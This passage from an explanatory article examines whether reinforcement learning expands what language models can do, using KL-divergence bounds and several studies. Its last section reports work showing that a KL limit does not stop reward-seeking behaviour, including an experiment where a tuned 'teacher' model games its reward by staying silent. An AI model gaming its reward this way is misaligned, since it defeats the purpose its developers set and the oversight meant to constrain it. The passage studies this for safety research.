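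In long reasoning traces the second term can be far larger. If the KL divergence on a mathematics problem is 100 nats and the tuned model always solves it, the divergence alone can't show how often the base model would solve it. If the base model succeeds half the time, the rarity of a solution accounts for only 0.7 nats. If it succeeds once in e¹⁰⁰ attempts, rarity accounts for all 100. If sampling shows that it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, rarity accounts for 6.9 nats, and the other 93 must come from how the tuned model writes its solutions.

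By the same identity, a rare behaviour can become universal without a large divergence. If fine-tuning takes a behaviour from one in 10,000 responses to all of them, and the relative proportions of the responses that show it stay the same, the divergence is only 9.2 nats. Over a 1,000-token response, that averages less than 0.01 nats per token.

### Counting the behaviour in base samples

The direct test of inclusion is to sample the base model and count how often the behaviour appears. The experimenter defines the behaviour in advance, samples both models on the same prompts, and has people or a classifier label the responses without knowing which model wrote them. Differences in wording then don't matter, because a refusal, for example, counts however it is phrased. Sampling also avoids teacher forcing, because the base model has to reach the behaviour by itself instead of continuing text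 that the tuned model has started.

When the base model never shows the behaviour in n independent samples, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. For example, 300 samples without the behaviour put the bound at about 1%, and 3,000 put it at about 0.1%, but neither result shows that the rate is zero.

Classifier errors matter most for rare behaviours. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of ordinary responses as refusals and the base model refuses 0.1% of the time, about ten of every eleven flags will be wrong. When only a few responses are flagged, someone should read them all.

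For short responses, likelihood scores can help estimate rates of a behaviour that are too low to detect by sampling the base model. The experimenter samples the tuned model and averages P_base / P_tuned, counting responses without the behaviour as zero. This estimates the base model's total probability for the versions of the behaviour that the tuned model writes. In the refusal example, the model that uses all 10,000 wordings gives a ratio of 0.1 every time, which is the correct rate. The model that always uses one phrase gives 0.00001, because it never writes the other 9,999 wordings. The method works poorly for long responses, because the ratios vary so widely that a few rare samples determine the average, and the estimate is usually too low.

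### Reasoning routes missing from 16 samples

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted the different methods models used to solve problems. They compared Qwen3-14B-Base with a version they had trained by RLVR on 48,000 mathematics problems. They sampled 16 responses from each model to each of 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming. A language model described the main strategy, or route, of each response. It then grouped the descriptions for each question without seeing which model had written the response or whether the answer was correct. A second model checked the labels. An algebraic simplification and an exhaustive search counted as different routes, but responses that differed only in notation or arithmetic did not.

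The RLVR model used an average of 2.66 routes per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. However, 487 of the RLVR model's 3,840 responses (12.7%) followed a route that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 responses to the same question.

This figure is easy to overinterpret, because a route's absence from 16 samples only shows that the base model uses it less than about 17% of the time. A route that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples. If it didn't appear and the RLVR model also used it 5% of the time, the RLVR responses that used it would still count toward the 12.7%.

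Some fresh base responses would also use routes missing from the first 16. A standard estimate of their share is the number of routes seen exactly once divided by the number of samples. If an average of one route per question appeared only once, about 6% of new base responses would follow an unseen route. With two, about 12% would, close to the RLVR model's 12.7%. The natural control is to compare a second set of 16 base responses with the first in the same way. The amount by which 12.7% exceeds that baseline would measure the effect of training.

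Individual questions can provide stronger evidence. In one programming question, the task is to find the places where one pattern occurs near another. All 16 base responses compared the positions pair by pair, while 11 of the 16 RLVR responses used binary search, a faster method that repeatedly halves the range to be searched. Binary search clearly became more common, but the base model might already have used it 10% of the time on this question without it appearing in 16 responses. The base model could certainly use the technique, since it did so in eight of its 16 responses to another question. The new routes may also include failed ones, because Cheng and colleagues included unfinished and incorrect solutions among those they labelled.

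A separate test of which problems each model could solve used many more samples. The table shows the number of correct responses out of 1,024 for six problems.

| Problem | Starting model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, placing chips on a grid | 3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025, a long recurrence | 0 | 1 |
| AIME 2025, the area of a region | 0 | 24 |
| CodeContests, switching on lamps | 0 | 74 |
| CodeContests, summing differences | 375 | 0 |
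| BoxNet, moving three boxes | 0 | 749 |

The first two rows could easily be due to chance. If both models had a success rate of 1 in 1,024, exactly one of them would solve the problem nearly half the time. Chance can't explain the last row. The starting model, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B, had a success rate below 0.29% with 95% confidence, and the RLVR model succeeded 73% of the time. That is at least a 250-fold increase and a convincing case of expansion at any threshold above 0.29%. But an increase from 0.29% to 73% requires a KL divergence of only 3.7 nats, so even a large gain in ability might barely show in a likelihood score.

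The gains on BoxNet, a set of planning puzzles, extended beyond this one problem. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the Qwen base model solved 34 of 100, the version trained on mathematics solved 51, and a version trained on mathematics and code solved 67. Wu and colleagues also found that ProRL stayed ahead of its starting model on BoxNet at the largest number of attempts they tried. On most other benchmarks, Cheng's team found the more familiar pattern, in which the trained models were more accurate on a single attempt but solved fewer problems than the base model with 1,024 attempts.

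### Problems chosen because base models failed

In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) collected problems that base models could not solve. They started with 53,682 competition-style problems and removed those that were hard to mark automatically. They kept only problems that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model had failed 16 times, and checked that at least one of two much stronger models could reproduce the official answer. After further sampling and filtering, 184 problems remained.

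They then gave 21 models 1,024 attempts at each problem. There were 181 problems that at least one model failed to solve, and 41 that all 11 of the models they classed as base models failed to solve. Two of those 11 had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

The paper reports each tuned model's expansion rate, which is the share of its base model's unsolved problems that the tuned model solved within 1,024 attempts. Readers can also use the paper's counts of unsolved problems to calculate how many problems each base model solved but its tuned model did not.

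| Tuned model | Training | Expansion rate | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | RLVR | 5.2% | 6 | 33 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | RLVR | 7.8% | 9 | 31 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | RLVR | 9.6% | 11 | 38 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | RLVR | 21.2% | 21 | 25 |
| Qwen3 4B | Distillation | 58.9% | 66 | 21 |
| Qwen3 8B | Distillation | 66.4% | 77 | 13 |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues treat every problem gained as genuine expansion, but choosing problems because the base model failed them guarantees some apparent gains. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts. It has a 60% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts, in which case the problem is counted as unsolved. In another 1,024 attempts, it has a 40% chance of solving the problem. An exact copy of the base model would therefore have an expansion rate above zero.

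The reported rates compare the tuned models with the original failures, not with a second set of base samples. The losses provide a rough check, because chance alone should produce about as many losses as gains when two models are equally able. The three smaller RLVR models lost three to six times as many problems as they gained, so they show no expansion overall, although a few of their new solutions may be real. Skywork's gains and losses were close. Its starting model was also used to screen the problems, so the selection was biased against that model in particular.

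The distilled models gained 66 and 77 problems and lost 21 and 13, differences too large to be due to chance. This supports the view that distillation can expand what a model can solve. The comparison with RLVR is loose, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge, because the models had different starting points and training data.

The base model may still be able to solve these problems in practice. For nearly all the models, the share of problems solved was still rising at 1,024 attempts, though more slowly than before. Most of the models also ran at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, and their success rates could be higher at temperature 1.

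To confirm that a tuned model can solve a problem the base model can't, the experimenter should draw new samples from both. If the tuned model succeeds hundreds of times in 1,024 attempts and the base model still never does, the gain is real at that sampling budget. A single success by the tuned model is very weak evidence of a gain.

### A behaviour can be included and still be unsafe

Developers often limit the KL divergence from the base model during reinforcement learning, partly to stop the tuned model from doing anything too strange. The lower bound implies that, under a limit of K nats, the tuned model can't always show a behaviour whose base rate is below e⁻ᴷ. But the limit only keeps the tuned model close to the base model, which may itself do harmful things.

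A limit of 10 nats would allow the tuned model to always show a harmful behaviour with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, or to show one with a base rate of 1 in a billion about half the time.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines a base model that imitates people whom the developers trust. If those people never take a certain action, but the base model takes it once in 1,000 times because it can't rule it out, the divergence from the people to the base model is only 0.001 nats. A tuned model identical to the base model has zero divergence from it, but the divergence from the tuned model to the people is infinite, because the tuned model sometimes takes an action they never would. A small divergence from the base model therefore doesn't guarantee a small divergence from the people it imitates.

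Cohen and colleagues also prove a more worrying result for an idealised imitator that weighs every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to simple ones. In a situation it has never seen, this imitator must assign some probability to simple behaviours consistent with its data, such as "from now on, do whatever maximises the reward". A reinforcement learner can switch to such a behaviour with a one-off increase in KL divergence from the imitator, then continue it with almost no further increase. The size of the increase depends on how simple the reward and the new situation are to describe, not on how safely the imitated people behaved. More training data helps only very slowly, because simple situations that have never occurred before keep arising.

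They tested part of this argument with Mixtral, a base model. A reinforcement learner based on Mixtral played a teacher, and the unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's lines. A separate classifier scored how positive the student's replies were, and the learner received that score as its reward. The experimenters capped the total KL divergence for each 256-token conversation at 10 or 20 nats.

With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to output nothing. The student tended to output nothing in return, and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher used much of its allowance in the first few turns. After that, staying silent used very little because the base model gave a high probability to the pattern continuing. With 10 nats, the teacher did this less consistently. GPT-3.5 rated the original base model's transcripts better in 88.7% of comparisons with the 20-nat teacher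 and 84.7% with the 10-nat teacher.

If a model always shows a behaviour and differs from its base model by 10 nats, the base model must show that behaviour at least once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that fraction of real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student making remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the behaviour is more common in the base model than among the people it learned from, and reinforcement learning then makes it more common still. The silent teacher meets the definition of inclusion at a threshold of 10 nats, even though it is worse at its job than the model it came from.

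Spreading the same total allowance over a longer conversation lowered the divergence per token, but empty replies remained about as frequent with an allowance of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total divergence instead of the average per token.

The experiment is small, and its result was unhelpful rather than dangerous. The theorem concerns an imitator that nobody could build, and Cohen and colleagues say they did not verify its assumption that the behaviours with the highest rewards tend to be simple. They propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible explanations of the data assigns to it. The probability left over is the chance that it asks a person for help. If one of those explanations is correct, the imitator never gives an action more probability than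 the trusted people would, so limiting divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from those people. Cohen and colleagues do not yet have a practical way to build this imitator.
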